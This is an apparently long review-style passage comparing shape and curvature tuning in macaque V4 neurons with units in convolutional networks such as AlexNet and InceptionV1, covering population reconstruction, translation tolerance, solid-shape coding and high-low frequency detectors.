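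If each neuron signals one piece of an outline, the responses of many neurons together should describe the whole outline. Pasupathy and Connor tested this in *Population coding of shape in area V4* (2002), using the 109 neurons they had already recorded. For a given shape, they placed a peak at each neuron's preferred curvature and position, with a height proportional to the neuron's response. They then smoothed the peaks into a surface and corrected it for uneven sampling.

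With only 109 neurons, some combinations of curvature and position had few peaks. So Pasupathy and Connor assumed that every neuron has counterparts with the same curvature preference at other angles, and added seven rotated copies of each, for a total of 872. The assumption is reasonable because the preferred positions of the recorded neurons did not differ significantly from an even spread around the circle.

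For a shape like a squashed raindrop, the surface had peaks for the sharp point at the top, the medium curves at the left and right, the two concavities beside the point and the broad curve at the bottom. A drawing procedure turned these peaks into an outline recognisable as the original. The main error was at the bottom, where the surface gave a curvature of 0.25 instead of the true 0.075, possibly because few recorded neurons preferred curves that gentle. For the 49 basic shapes, the median error was 0.07 in curvature and 4 degrees in position.

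These errors would be larger under a stricter test. Pasupathy and Connor measured the distance from each peak to the nearest point on the true curvature profile, so the measure ignores any feature that has no peak. They also tested on the same shapes they had used to estimate the neurons' preferences, although the fitted preferences did predict responses to shapes held out of the fit.

The reconstruction shows that the responses contain information about the outline, but not whether later areas read the population in this way. A monkey's brain has no need to redraw the shape, and Pasupathy and Connor describe the drawing step only as a way to visualise the result. In the conference abstract *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4*, Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026) still describe the contribution of these populations to perception as unknown.

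### The bias towards sharp curvature

In the 2001 experiment, the neurons' preferred curvatures covered the full range, but the neurons most often preferred sharp convex pieces, between 0.5 and 1. The stimuli may partly explain this, because they included no sharp concavities. However, the 1999 stimuli did include them, and the neurons still favoured convex features.

Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011), in *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, recorded 165 V4 neurons using a random procedure that adapted the stimuli during the experiment, so it could explore an unlimited range of contours rather than a fixed list of shapes. The responses were strongly weighted towards sharp curvature, both convex and concave. The preference for sharp curvature seen in 2001 therefore also appeared with this method, but concave curvature mattered more than the 2001 results had suggested.

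Carlson and colleagues explain the preference for sharp curvature by sparse coding, the principle that also produces edge filters from photographs. Sharp bends are uncommon in object outlines but help to identify objects. A neuron tuned for gentle curvature would respond to some part of almost every object, while one tuned for a sharp bend would not respond to most objects. Carlson and colleagues simulated V4 populations with different degrees of sparseness. Without a sparseness constraint, the simulated neurons mostly preferred low curvature. As the constraint became stronger, their preferences shifted towards sharp convex and concave curvature until they matched the recordings.

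The simulation makes sparseness a plausible cause, but the match depends on the strength of the sparseness constraint, as it did for the sparse coding models of V1. An independent measurement of sparseness in V4 would therefore make the explanation much more convincing. Existing measurements give it little support. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites work showing that sparseness does not increase from V1 to V4, and that visual neurons generally have distributed rather than strongly sparse responses. The explanation could still hold, since a population can be sparse for object outlines without being sparse for whole photographs.

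Sparseness also doesn't obviously explain why neurons favoured convex over concave features in the earlier experiments, but geometry may. *Shape recognition* notes that a closed shape always has at least as many convexities as concavities, and that the convexities form its outer boundary. Along any simple closed outline, the convex turns add up to 360 degrees more than the concave ones. Pasupathy and Connor mention a further reason from work on perception: convexities tend to define an object's parts, and concavities tend to mark the joints between them.

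### Finer structure inside the receptive field

In *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues (2013) looked more closely at whether a neuron keeps its preference across the receptive field. They made contours by joining three short bars end to end, at five levels of curvature from a straight line to a C shape and at up to 16 orientations. While two macaques held their gaze still, the researchers flashed these contours for 16 milliseconds each at 25 positions. They showed single bars on a finer grid of 225 positions.

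Of 93 neurons, 80 were selective for shape. Neurons that preferred straight or slightly curved contours kept the same preferred shape and orientation across the receptive field. Neurons that preferred C shapes still preferred strong curvature at different positions, but the preferred orientation of the curve changed. Responses at two positions tended to be less similar in neurons that preferred more curved shapes.

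Nandy and colleagues also reproduced the results of the earlier position tests, which this finding seems to contradict. When they compared only the most and least preferred shapes, as those tests had done, the preferred shape drew the stronger response throughout the receptive field. The variation appeared only when they compared the full set of shapes. Comparing two shapes can rule out a sensitive spot, but it can't show that the whole pattern of preferences stays the same.

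With single bars, neurons that preferred straight contours had the same best orientation throughout the receptive field, while in neurons that preferred curves the best orientation varied from place to place. Nandy and colleagues therefore propose that V4 neurons simply pool orientation signals from earlier areas, and that a neuron becomes tuned for curves when those signals differ in orientation. An InceptionV1 curve detector works similarly, giving more weight to earlier units whose orientation matches each part of the curve. Its weights were measured directly, however, whereas Nandy and colleagues inferred the pooling in V4 from neurons' responses.

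*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found more tolerance when it reanalysed 39 V4 neurons from a study that had shown closed shapes at several positions. When the shapes moved by a sixth of the receptive field's diameter, one neuron's responses to 56 of them had a correlation of 0.97 with its responses at the centre. The best neurons therefore tolerate small shifts very well, at least for complete silhouettes. The two studies used different stimuli, presentation times and measures of tolerance, so a fair comparison with a network unit would have to copy one study's procedure exactly.

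### Patches of cortex that prefer curves

Electrodes sample neurons one place at a time, so it is hard to see how tuning is arranged across V4. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) used intrinsic signal imaging, which records small changes in the light that active cortex reflects, and two-photon calcium imaging, which resolves single cells. They found patches less than a millimetre across whose neurons preferred curved contours to ones made of straight lines. These patches were about as large as the patches for orientation but tended to be separate from them. Within the curvature patches, neurons that preferred circles and neurons that preferred curves facing a certain way formed smaller clusters.

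Hu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey*, also found such patches and report that they are ordered from low to high curvature. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* describes separate clusters for curves and for corners in awake macaques. When the experimenters tested the neurons with stimuli made of hexagon segments, the two preferences differed mainly in smoothness.

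Three studies with overlapping methods make it fairly certain that neurons with similar curvature preferences cluster together. However, Tang and colleagues also found that neighbouring neurons varied considerably in their tuning for other shapes. Clustering also makes curve neurons harder to count, because an electrode in a curve patch will record from many of them, while one a millimetre away may record from few.

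### Texture, colour and blur

V4 also carries information about properties that the silhouette experiments kept constant. Every silhouette had a sharp edge and one uniform colour, with no texture or internal detail. The review *Feature integration and object representations along the dorsal stream visual hierarchy* describes V4 neurons tuned for hue regardless of brightness, with preferences that are not limited to the red–green and blue–yellow axes.

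*Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* reports neurons tuned to both the shape of a boundary and how blurred it is. The formula for curvature and position ignores blur, so it would predict the same response from such a neuron to a sharp star and a blurred one, and at least one of those predictions would be wrong. Tuning for properties like blur probably accounts for some of the variance that the formula does not explain in natural viewing.

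### Models that start from photographs

Researchers can avoid choosing a list of curves and corners in advance. They fit a digital twin to a neuron's responses to photographs, then use the twin to compute the neuron's most exciting input. However, the twin's features often come from a network already trained on images.

In 2018, Abbasi-Asl, Chen and colleagues used a method called DeepTune to apply this approach to 71 V4 neurons tested with thousands of natural images. For each neuron, they built 18 models from features of image-classification networks and combined them to produce a preferred image, which made the image less likely to reflect the quirks of one model. The preferred images contained a range of shapes and textures, including several types of curvature. The models also suggested that nearly half of the neurons had strong suppressive tuning, meaning that some image features reliably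 reduced their response.

Suppression on this scale fits the inhibitory second peaks in the 2001 data. It also fits recent evidence, cited in *Dual-feature selectivity*, that V4 neurons carry information through both increases and decreases in activity. A picture of a neuron's preferred stimulus does not show the decreases, so a match between such pictures and a network's feature visualizations covers only part of each cell's behaviour.

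Willeke, Restivo and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to more than 1,200 V4 neurons. They used a model to compute a most exciting input for each neuron, then tested these images in the animal. The images contained textures, shapes and even eye-like structures, a much wider range of features than the silhouettes could have revealed. Neurons recorded along the same probe, which ran perpendicular to the cortical surface, tended to prefer similar features, and the whole population fell into groups.

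These methods show that V4 represents curves among other features, but they do not establish how common curve neurons are. Synthesised images have no labels, and many contain a curve inside a texture or a coloured pattern, so the count depends on who sorts them and by what rule. Newer digital twins share this problem and have other limits. The twin in *Letting the neural code speak* reached the accuracy threshold for only about half of the V4 neurons, so a count based on it would leave out the rest. The 2025 twin that predicts the average activity of small patches of cortex is well suited to mapping clusters, but averaging hides the differences between neighbouring neurons that Tang and colleagues found.

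### How a V4 neuron differs from a curve detector

The top of a ball and an arched notch cut into the bottom of a block are both arches, but a network curve detector and a curvature-tuned V4 neuron would respond to them differently. Filling in a shape made little difference to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, so a detector for arches should respond to both. In the V4 formula, the top of the ball has positive curvature at 90 degrees and the notch has negative curvature at 270 degrees, so a neuron with a single, reasonably narrow peak could not respond well to both.

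V4 neurons thus encode a curve together with which side of it belongs to the object and where the object's centre lies. Pasupathy and Connor showed this only for silhouettes small enough to fit inside an average receptive field. A network unit could in principle develop the same tuning once its receptive field was large enough to contain a whole object, which is one reason to look for it in layers deeper than the one with the curve detectors.

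Curve detectors and V4 neurons also differ in the curvatures they cover. The ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 prefer a similar radius and differ mainly in the direction their curve faces, while V4 neurons have preferences from concave to sharply convex. The most common preference in the 2001 sample, a sharp convex point, would not count as a curve under Olah and colleagues' narrow definition. When Cammarata and colleagues gradually rounded a corner, the curve detector's response rose. For the V4 cell in the worked example, the formula predicts that the response would fall from 0.985k to 0.83k and then to 0.16k. The closest network counterpart of that cell is probably a corner unit, so a comparison limited to curve detectors would leave out many V4 neurons.

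Splitting tuning curves into harmonics, as Fel and colleagues did for InceptionV1, allows a more direct comparison of how sharply the neurons and the network's features are tuned for direction. For an example V4 neuron with a Gaussian position tuning width of 26.7 degrees, the first four harmonics account for about 57, 30, 10 and 2 per cent of the variance, compared with 44, 26, 17 and 7 per cent for the network's raw responses. The neuron's tuning is therefore similar but somewhat broader. However, Pasupathy and Connor chose this neuron as a clear case, and tuning widths in their sample varied greatly. At a width of 60 degrees, the first harmonic would account for about 96 per cent of the variance.

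Curve detectors and V4 neurons may differ less in their tolerance to shifts than the textbook account implies. A curve detector should respond less when a curve moves off the path of its positive weights. In V4, the neurons that best keep their full pattern of preferences across the receptive field prefer straight contours. Evidence from Nandy and colleagues suggests that the V4 neurons most like curve detectors tolerate shifts least.

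## Network units tested with the stimuli used on V4

The curve-detector experiments and the V4 experiments used different pictures, so a difference between their results could come from the pictures rather than from the units or neurons. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) avoided this problem in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They showed AlexNet the silhouettes from Pasupathy and Connor's 2001 experiment and scored its units with the same formula for curvature and position that had described the V4 neurons. They coined "artiphysiology" to mean studying a network unit the way an electrophysiologist studies a neuron.

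### Silhouettes for a network

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Every unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole of the previous layer, and the last layer has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories the network learned to name. Pospisil and colleagues tested each convolutional unit only at the centre of the image, since its copies elsewhere use the same filter. That left 22,096 distinct units, counting each one again after every further step in its layer, such as the cutoff at zero. Nearly three-quarters of them are in the sixth and seventh layers, so these two layers dominate any figure calculated across the whole network.

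The stimuli were 362 images of white shapes on black, made from 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. The largest disc was 32 pixels wide in an image of 227 pixels. The shapes therefore fitted inside the receptive fields of second-layer units, which are 51 pixels wide, with some room to shift them. The widest receptive fields in the fifth layer are 163 pixels, so the same disc covers only a fifth of their width, compared with three-quarters of the receptive field's width in the monkey experiment. Pospisil and colleagues report that larger shapes did not substantially change their results.

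AlexNet was trained on photographs, so plain silhouettes might have had little effect on it. In the convolutional layers, silhouettes produced on average at least as wide a range of responses as photographs did. From the sixth layer onwards, the range was a third to a half of that for photographs. Across the network, 13 per cent of units responded to no silhouette, and another 7 per cent responded to exactly one. Pospisil and colleagues excluded every unit whose response sparsity fell outside the range of the recorded V4 neurons. This prevented meaningless fits, but it also meant that the remaining units already resembled V4 neurons in sparsity.

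### Curvature fits, layer by layer

For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 16 values each for the formula's preferred curvature, its preferred position and the two tolerances, a total of 65,536 combinations. They kept the combination whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. They also refitted the 109 V4 neurons from 2001 the same way and got a median correlation of 0.48.

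The formula fitted many units well. Unit 113 of the second layer, with a correlation of 0.78, preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that drew its strongest responses all had one. One of the best-fitted V4 neurons, with a correlation of 0.76, preferred the same kind of point on the left. To check that the formula could not fit just any set of responses, Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes. The correlation had been above 0.07 for 99 per cent of units before the shuffle, and it was below 0.07 for 99 per cent afterwards.

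The median fit rose modestly with depth, and in every layer from the second to the eighth it was somewhat higher than the V4 median. But neurons' responses, unlike those of network units, vary from one presentation to the next, which lowers their measured fit. After a correction for this noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. The upper ends of the two distributions nearly coincided, although the best V4 neuron, at 0.80, had a better fit than any network unit.

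### Tolerance to shifts

Pasupathy and Connor had checked each neuron's tolerance to shifts with only two shapes. Pospisil and colleagues ran a fuller check on the network. They moved the whole set of shapes sideways in steps of two pixels and calculated a score for translation invariance, TI, over all pairs of positions at which the shapes fitted inside the receptive field:

TI = Σ cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ sd(pᵢ) · sd(pⱼ)

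Here pᵢ is the list of the unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, cov is the covariance of two such lists and sd is a list's standard deviation. With only two positions, TI is the ordinary correlation between the lists. With more than two, positions where the unit responds strongly get more weight. Suppose a unit responds to three shapes with 10, 4 and 1 at the centre. If its responses to them at another position are 5, 2 and 0.5, TI is 1, although every response has halved. If its responses there are 1, 4 and 10, TI is −0.93, although the average response has not changed.

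Unit 113 scored only 0.70. When the shapes were 13 pixels to the left of centre, its overall response was still 87 per cent of the maximum, but it responded to different shapes, and the correlation with its responses at the centre was near zero. Most second-layer units behaved this way. Tolerance rose much more steeply with depth than the curvature fits did. Only the fifth to eighth layers had medians close to or above the median of the 39 V4 neurons that an earlier experiment had tested at several positions.

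Unit 3591 in the seventh layer was the most V4-like on the two measures combined, with a curvature fit of about 0.77 and a TI of about 0.9. The best V4 values were 0.80 and 0.97, but they come from different neurons in different experiments, so there may be no V4 neuron with both. Nandy and colleagues found that, for short contours, the V4 neurons most selective for curves tolerated shifts least. If the same is true for silhouettes, the best network units could be more tolerant than any V4 neuron with equally clear curvature tuning.

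Pospisil and colleagues set no threshold for the two measures together, so they give no count of V4-like units. Of the 100 random units they plotted from the seventh layer, many scored better than the average V4 neuron, but only a few came close to the best V4 values. Most of the 100 units they plotted from the second layer were much further from those values.

### What the untrained network rules out

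Pospisil and colleagues repeated both tests on an AlexNet with random weights. About 14 per cent of its units had curvature fits above 0.5, and none reached the upper range of the trained network or of V4. Its tolerance to shifts differed even more from the trained network's. In the fully connected layers, untrained units very rarely exceeded the median tolerance of the trained units.

The loss of tolerance contradicts a common belief that convolutional networks tolerate shifts by design. Convolution guarantees only that when the image moves, the pattern of activity in a layer moves with it. A neighbouring copy of the unit then responds, while the original unit receives a different part of the image. Pooling over three by three positions absorbs only small shifts. A sixth-layer unit has separate weights for every position in the fifth layer's maps, so it will tolerate larger shifts only if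 those weights are similar across positions. In a preliminary analysis, Pospisil and colleagues found that units with more uniform weights tolerated shifts better, although the relationship was weaker in higher layers.

The control shows that AlexNet's layout alone does not produce V4-like units. It also shows that a moderate fit is weak evidence that a unit is V4-like, because one in seven units with random weights fitted the formula better than the median V4 neuron did before the correction for noise.

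The control does not show which part of the training is responsible. The trained network learned from labeled photographs, and one trained on photographs without labels might have done as well. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* gives some reason to think that labels matter. It compared 23 networks trained on different tasks and found that the features of networks trained to classify images predicted V4 responses best, while the choice of task mattered less for V1. But it used combinations of units to predict responses to photographs, so it does not test where curvature tuning comes from.

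The untrained network's weights came from a narrow bell curve, and training changes their size and spread as well as their arrangement. A change in size and spread was enough to produce some opponency in Harris and colleagues' colour networks, so shuffling AlexNet's trained weights would have been a stricter control.

The result on tolerance is also partly specific to AlexNet. InceptionV1 and the ResNets average each channel over the whole image before their last layer, so that layer should tolerate shifts fairly well even with random weights. Untrained versions of these networks would probably look more like V4 on this measure than the untrained AlexNet did.

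### What excites the V4-like units in photographs

A silhouette contains lines as well as an outline, so a good fit cannot show whether a unit detects the boundary of an object. Pospisil and colleagues therefore took the ten units that scored best on the two measures in each layer from the second to the eighth, and searched 50,000 photographs for the patches that excited and suppressed them most. They then traced each response back through the connections that contributed most to it, to find which parts of the patch caused it.

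The boundary interpretation failed in the second layer. Lines at one orientation excited unit 113 most, and texture roughly at right angles to them suppressed it. A silhouette with a long edge running to a point at the upper left contains a line at that orientation, which explains the good fit. The pattern on a bedspread or a chair cushion excited another second-layer unit as strongly as the edge of an object did.

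Responses in the middle layers fit the boundary interpretation better. Unit 144 of the fifth layer had a fitted preference for a sharp point at the top of the shape. Wolf ears and steeples excited it most in photographs, and rounded forms suppressed it. Unit 161 in the same layer responded to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads, and unit 156 of the third layer responded to the lower edges of light objects, particularly dog paws. Several other units detected whole circles, including one that responded most to vehicle wheels.

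Even in these layers, the fit can conflict with the photographs. For the dog-paw unit, the best fit had a position tolerance of 171 degrees, the widest that Pospisil and colleagues tried. At that tolerance, the formula still predicts 57 per cent of the best response when the curve is on the opposite side of the shape. The fit therefore describes a unit whose response depends little on the curve's position, whereas the photographs suggest a unit that responds to lower edges.

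Silhouettes were much weaker stimuli than photographs for units in the deeper layers. The best photograph produced about twice the response of the best silhouette in the second to fourth layers, four to five times in the sixth and seventh, and more than eight times in the last. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that these units combine shape with other properties, including texture and colour.

The last-layer units are especially informative because each one signals a known category. Of the ten most V4-like units, half stood for animals with pointed ears or horns (kit fox, grey fox, red wolf, red fox and impala) and half for rounded objects such as golf balls and bathing caps. The red wolf unit had a curvature fit of 0.73 and a TI of 0.91, which would make a V4 neuron a good example of boundary tuning. A physiologist who tested it only with silhouettes would conclude that it detects a slight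 concavity near the top of an object. That would fairly describe its responses to silhouettes but miss that it signals red wolves. Pospisil and colleagues raise the possibility that V4 neurons that seem to encode curvature might also be selective for the textures or colours of objects that matter to the monkey.

### Matching single neurons to single units

Pospisil and colleagues also compared the V4 neurons directly with all 22,096 units to find the best match for each neuron. They chose the unit and fitted the formula on a random four-fifths of the data, tested both on the remaining fifth, and repeated this 50 times. The formula predicted 56 neurons better and a network unit predicted 53 better, but the difference was significant for only 21 neurons, 11 of them in favour of the formula.

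The network units and the formula could have done equally well by explaining different parts of the responses. To test this, Pospisil and colleagues removed whatever the formula explained. The best unit's median correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the formula on the original responses. The network units therefore mostly capture what the formula captures. Their advantage is that they work on any image, whereas the formula needs a list of boundary pieces. Neither predicts individual neurons closely, partly because the recordings are noisy.

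Models built for V4 may come closer. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* reports a median correlation of 0.60 on test data for its model, SparseShape, and 0.57 for an older model, HMAX. SparseShape has an extra stage that signals whether a curve bulges outwards or inwards, which makes its units sensitive to the position of a shape. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.47 from Pospisil and colleagues, who used the network's units unchanged, because the modellers adjusted their models to the V4 data.

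The reviewers of the AlexNet study disagreed about its value. Their main objection was that the result was inevitable, because brains and networks both develop from natural images, and object borders are important in both. They thought it more important to compare how tuning is distributed in the two populations. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the macaques had grown up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's categories, and that people could also have called it unsurprising if the network had lacked some property of V4. They conceded that only a minority of units match the V4 model once the photographs and the strength of the responses are also considered.

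Pospisil and colleagues are right that the result was not inevitable, but the reviewers' question about distributions is still largely unanswered. The study compares how well the formula fits the two populations and how well they tolerate shifts, but not which curvatures they prefer. It lists the fits of 16 example units. Five prefer the sharp convex curvatures that are most common in V4, but only one of the nine units from the fifth to eighth layers does. The authors did not choose the examples at random, so this is only a hint that the deep layers favour gentler curves than V4 does.

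### Solid shape in V4 and in AlexNet's third layer

Experiments that use only silhouettes, which are flat, cannot show whether a neuron prefers solid objects. Researchers had earlier concluded that V4 does not encode three-dimensional shape to any significant degree, but they had tested only a limited set of curved surfaces with sharply cut edges. Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) tested a much larger range of shapes in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*.

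The experimenters recorded neurons in two awake macaques and used a genetic algorithm to choose the stimuli. The first generation consisted of 80 random solid shapes with several joined limbs, in two lineages of 40. Shapes that produced strong responses were more likely to be carried into the next generation in altered form, with a limb added, removed, bent or thickened. The experimenters also showed some of the most effective shapes in four versions with the same outline: solid with a matt surface, solid with a polished surface, flat and bright, and flat and dark.

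For each neuron, Srinath and colleagues calculated a solid preference:

SP = (S − F) / max(S, F)

S is the total response to the solid versions, using the better of the two surfaces, and F is the total response to the flat versions, using the better of the two contrasts. The index runs from −1 for a neuron that responds only to flat shapes to 1 for one that responds only to solid shapes. One example neuron had an index of 0.568, so its responses to flat shapes were about 43 per cent as strong as its responses to solid ones.

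Of 143 neurons, 94 (65.7 per cent) had an index above zero, though the paper's summary gives the share as "roughly half". Neither figure is the size of a separate class of cells, because the index varied continuously and its distribution peaked near zero. For most neurons, responses to the solid and flat versions of the same shapes were also highly correlated.

A solid preference could come from shading or contrast without any sensitivity to depth, so Srinath and colleagues ran three controls. They varied the contrast of the shapes for 11 neurons with a clear solid preference, and the average index fell from 0.46 to 0.26. For 11 neurons with a clear preference, they used random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that show depth only through the difference between the two eyes' views, and the average fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Both averages remained significantly above zero, and some of the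 fall would have happened anyway because they had picked neurons with high scores. In the third control, they rendered shapes as if made of chrome or glass, and 20 of 25 neurons still responded more to the originally effective shape than to the ineffective one. The controls are convincing for some neurons, but the samples are small.

Srinath and colleagues then looked for the AlexNet unit that best matched each V4 neuron's responses to the same shapes. The highest correlations were in the third layer, and most of these units also responded more strongly to solid shapes. They then ran the genetic algorithm on each of that layer's 384 units for 20 generations. Because they had not mapped the units' receptive fields, they let the size and position of the shapes evolve too. They discarded eight units that responded weakly or not at all. The remaining 376 had a mean solid preference of 0.15, significantly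 above zero, and the distribution looked much like that of the V4 neurons.

Srinath and colleagues found similar distributions of one index in the network units and the V4 neurons, and they call the finding preliminary. This falls short of the "nearly identical responses" that the National Eye Institute described when it announced the study. The network also went through fewer controls than the neurons. The third-layer units were tested with two surfaces, two flat contrasts and several colours, but not with the chrome and glass versions. AlexNet takes a single image, so it cannot be tested with random-dot stereograms. Srinath and colleagues also did not test an untrained network. A unit that responds to smooth changes of brightness would prefer a shaded shape to a uniform one without representing its depth, and none of the network tests rules this out.

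Later work from the same laboratory makes that explanation more plausible. Chen, Srinath and Connor (2025), in *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, traced the responses of AlexNet's third layer back to its first two layers. They hypothesised from this that V4 neurons for solid shape take their input almost entirely from colourless signals at low spatial frequencies, while neurons for flat shape depend more on colour contrast. Shading produces signals of the first kind. Their conference abstract describes initial tests in monkeys but gives no results. The stereogram control suggests that shading is not the V4 neurons' only input, so the network could match their preferences through a simpler computation.

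How networks recognise objects is another reason for caution. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested three newer networks, ResNet-50, ViT-16 and Swin. In people, the benefit of shading and internal contours depends on whether the object appears in a typical view. If a network benefited equally for typical and atypical views, that would suggest it uses these cues as extra detail in the image instead of representing the solid object.

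The recordings show that calling V4 an area for flat contours is too narrow, but they do not overturn the work with silhouettes. Srinath and colleagues treat the curvature of an outline as a one-dimensional slice through the two-dimensional curvature of a surface. A neuron that responds to a rounded limb pointing to the lower left will therefore also respond, less strongly, to a silhouette with a rounded projection there. Calcium imaging in anaesthetised monkeys also found separate clusters of neurons for solid and flat shapes, so flat shape seems to have its own place in V4. According to *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning*, classical studies typically examined the dimensions of V4 tuning in isolation, and solid shape is another dimension that the silhouettes held constant.

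AlexNet's third layer seems to contain signals related to solid shape, although the network was trained only to name objects, which does not obviously require them. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared 23 networks and suggests that learning to recognise objects may be enough to produce selectivity for both flat and solid shape. The features of two classification tasks together gave one of the best models of V4, although networks trained on other tasks, including three-dimensional ones, captured some aspects of V4 that individual classification networks missed.

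### Newer networks

Few studies have tested the visual cortex and a network with the same controlled stimuli, and most of those used networks from 2012 to 2014. *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces* compared AlexNet with single neurons from V1, V4 and inferotemporal cortex in four anaesthetised monkeys. From the second layer onwards, AlexNet's correlations with V4 were mostly stronger than those with inferotemporal cortex, which broadly agrees with the middle-layer matches for silhouettes and solid shapes. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018), in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, similarly used flat shapes to compare inferotemporal neurons, one stage beyond V4, with AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

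The clearest test of a newer network is in the 2026 conference abstract by Wube and colleagues. They recorded from V4 in one young macaque with a 96-electrode array while the animal viewed natural shapes and synthetic ones that lacked some natural cues. Some of the synthetic shapes had the same local curvature statistics as the natural ones. A linear classifier, which weights and adds the recorded signals, identified natural shapes from the V4 activity twice as accurately as synthetic ones.

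In the same analysis, intermediate layers of AlexNet and VGG showed only a modest advantage for natural shapes. The advantage was much larger in ConvNeXt, a 2022 design, with accuracy gains of 43.5 per cent for local cues and 63.1 per cent for global cues. Wube and colleagues group ConvNeXt with transformers, but it is a convolutional network, so we can't tell from the abstract how transformers would do. The test also measures what a classifier can read from a whole population of units, so it doesn't show whether any single unit resembles a V4 neuron.

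AlexNet and ConvNeXt differ in this test, so AlexNet's results may not be typical of vision networks. Pospisil and colleagues showed in AlexNet that training on labelled photographs can produce units that pass a physiologist's tests for boundary tuning, but finding out whether such units usually form requires testing several networks. There seems to be no published repeat of the full test, with silhouettes, shifts and an untrained control, on a recent design. A repeat would take little computation, since it needs only 362 images at a few dozen positions. Testing transformers would first require decisions about how to present the shapes, because even in the first layer their units have no small receptive field in which to centre a shape.

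A repeat could also use stimuli that make it less likely for a unit to look V4-like by accident. Networks tend to rely on texture more than primates do, and plain silhouettes cannot reveal this. Lieber et al. (2025), in *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*, created images that change gradually from an object into a texture. Testing units on these images would show whether those that look V4-like on silhouettes still respond to shape when texture competes with it.

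## High-low frequency detectors and bipartite cells in mouse V1

Physiologists had recorded neurons that respond to edges, colours and curves before anyone trained InceptionV1, so researchers studying its units knew some of the features they might find. They did not expect high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and a coarser pattern on the other. Neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that this feature might later be found in animals, and Ding and colleagues have since described mouse V1 neurons with a similar preference. Whether the suggestion counts as a successful prediction depends on how closely the neurons resemble the detectors and how Ding and colleagues arrived at their finding.

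### Fifteen units that respond to a change of texture

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen of these units among the 256 in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1. Feature visualization always produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, even when the researchers rewarded variety among them.

Many of the photographs that excite the units show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, or the lettering of a watermark. The change of texture in such photographs may not fall on the edge of an object. The researchers therefore conclude that the units detect a change in spatial frequency, which often, but not always, marks an object's boundary.

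In a controlled test, the units were shown drawn images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, at different rotations and ratios between the two frequencies. Each unit responded only within a limited range of orientations. Together, the units covered the full 360 degrees, as the curve detectors roughly do, because fine texture to the left of coarse texture is a different stimulus from its mirror image.

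### Two components behind every detector

Curve detectors get their orientation from earlier units that already respond to oriented lines and arcs, whereas high-low frequency detectors get theirs mostly from the spatial arrangement of their inputs. The strongest third-layer inputs to high-low frequency detectors fall into two groups shared by all the detectors, one for fine texture and one for coarse.

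The researchers checked this grouping by factorizing the weights. If w(u, x) is the weight onto a detector from third-layer unit u at position x, the method looks for the closest approximation of the form

w(u, x) ≈ h(u) · p(x) + l(u) · q(x)

Here h(u) and l(u) are unit u's contributions to the two components, and neither can be negative. The maps p and q can have either sign and differ between detectors. In tests on patterns of a single frequency, one component responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, and neither depended much on the pattern's orientation. The two maps were nearly opposite, so where fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it.

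In a simplified version of this arrangement, the fine component has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and the coarse component has the reverse. Each component outputs 1 for its own kind of texture and 0 for anything else, including plain grey.

| Left side | Right side | Fine component | Coarse component | Response after the cutoff at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
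| Coarse | Fine | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | Coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine | Grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey | Coarse | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This detector responds to a transition between fine and coarse texture in only one direction, and not to uniform texture of either kind. Its response does not depend on which fine texture is on the left or exactly where the stripes fall, because the component signals only how fine the pattern is.

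The fine component in InceptionV1 also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear on the fine side of the feature visualizations. A few inputs do not fit the scheme well. For example, unit 181 of the third layer already responds to a contrast between textures, so one would expect a strip of positive weights along the boundary, but it contributes like a general detector of fine texture. The two components may separate cleanly in InceptionV1 because its design compresses the third layer's output into a few channels before the next filter. Factorization gave similar components in networks without this compression, so the compression cannot be the whole explanation.

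### From texture changes to object boundaries

The fifth layer uses the detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Among the 20 fifth-layer units with the largest total weights from the detectors, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Unit 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries and also takes input from edge, colour-contrast and line-end units. Detectors for fine-to-coarse changes excite it whether the fine side is on the left or the right, which makes sense because an object can lie on either side of its own edge. Negative weights from the detectors can help a unit detect a continuous surface, since a change of texture across an area is evidence against one.

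*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also shows similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. Each network has its own family of these units covering the full circle of directions. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet again gave one fine and one coarse component with nearly opposite maps. An AlexNet trained on scene photographs had some candidate detectors for three directions.

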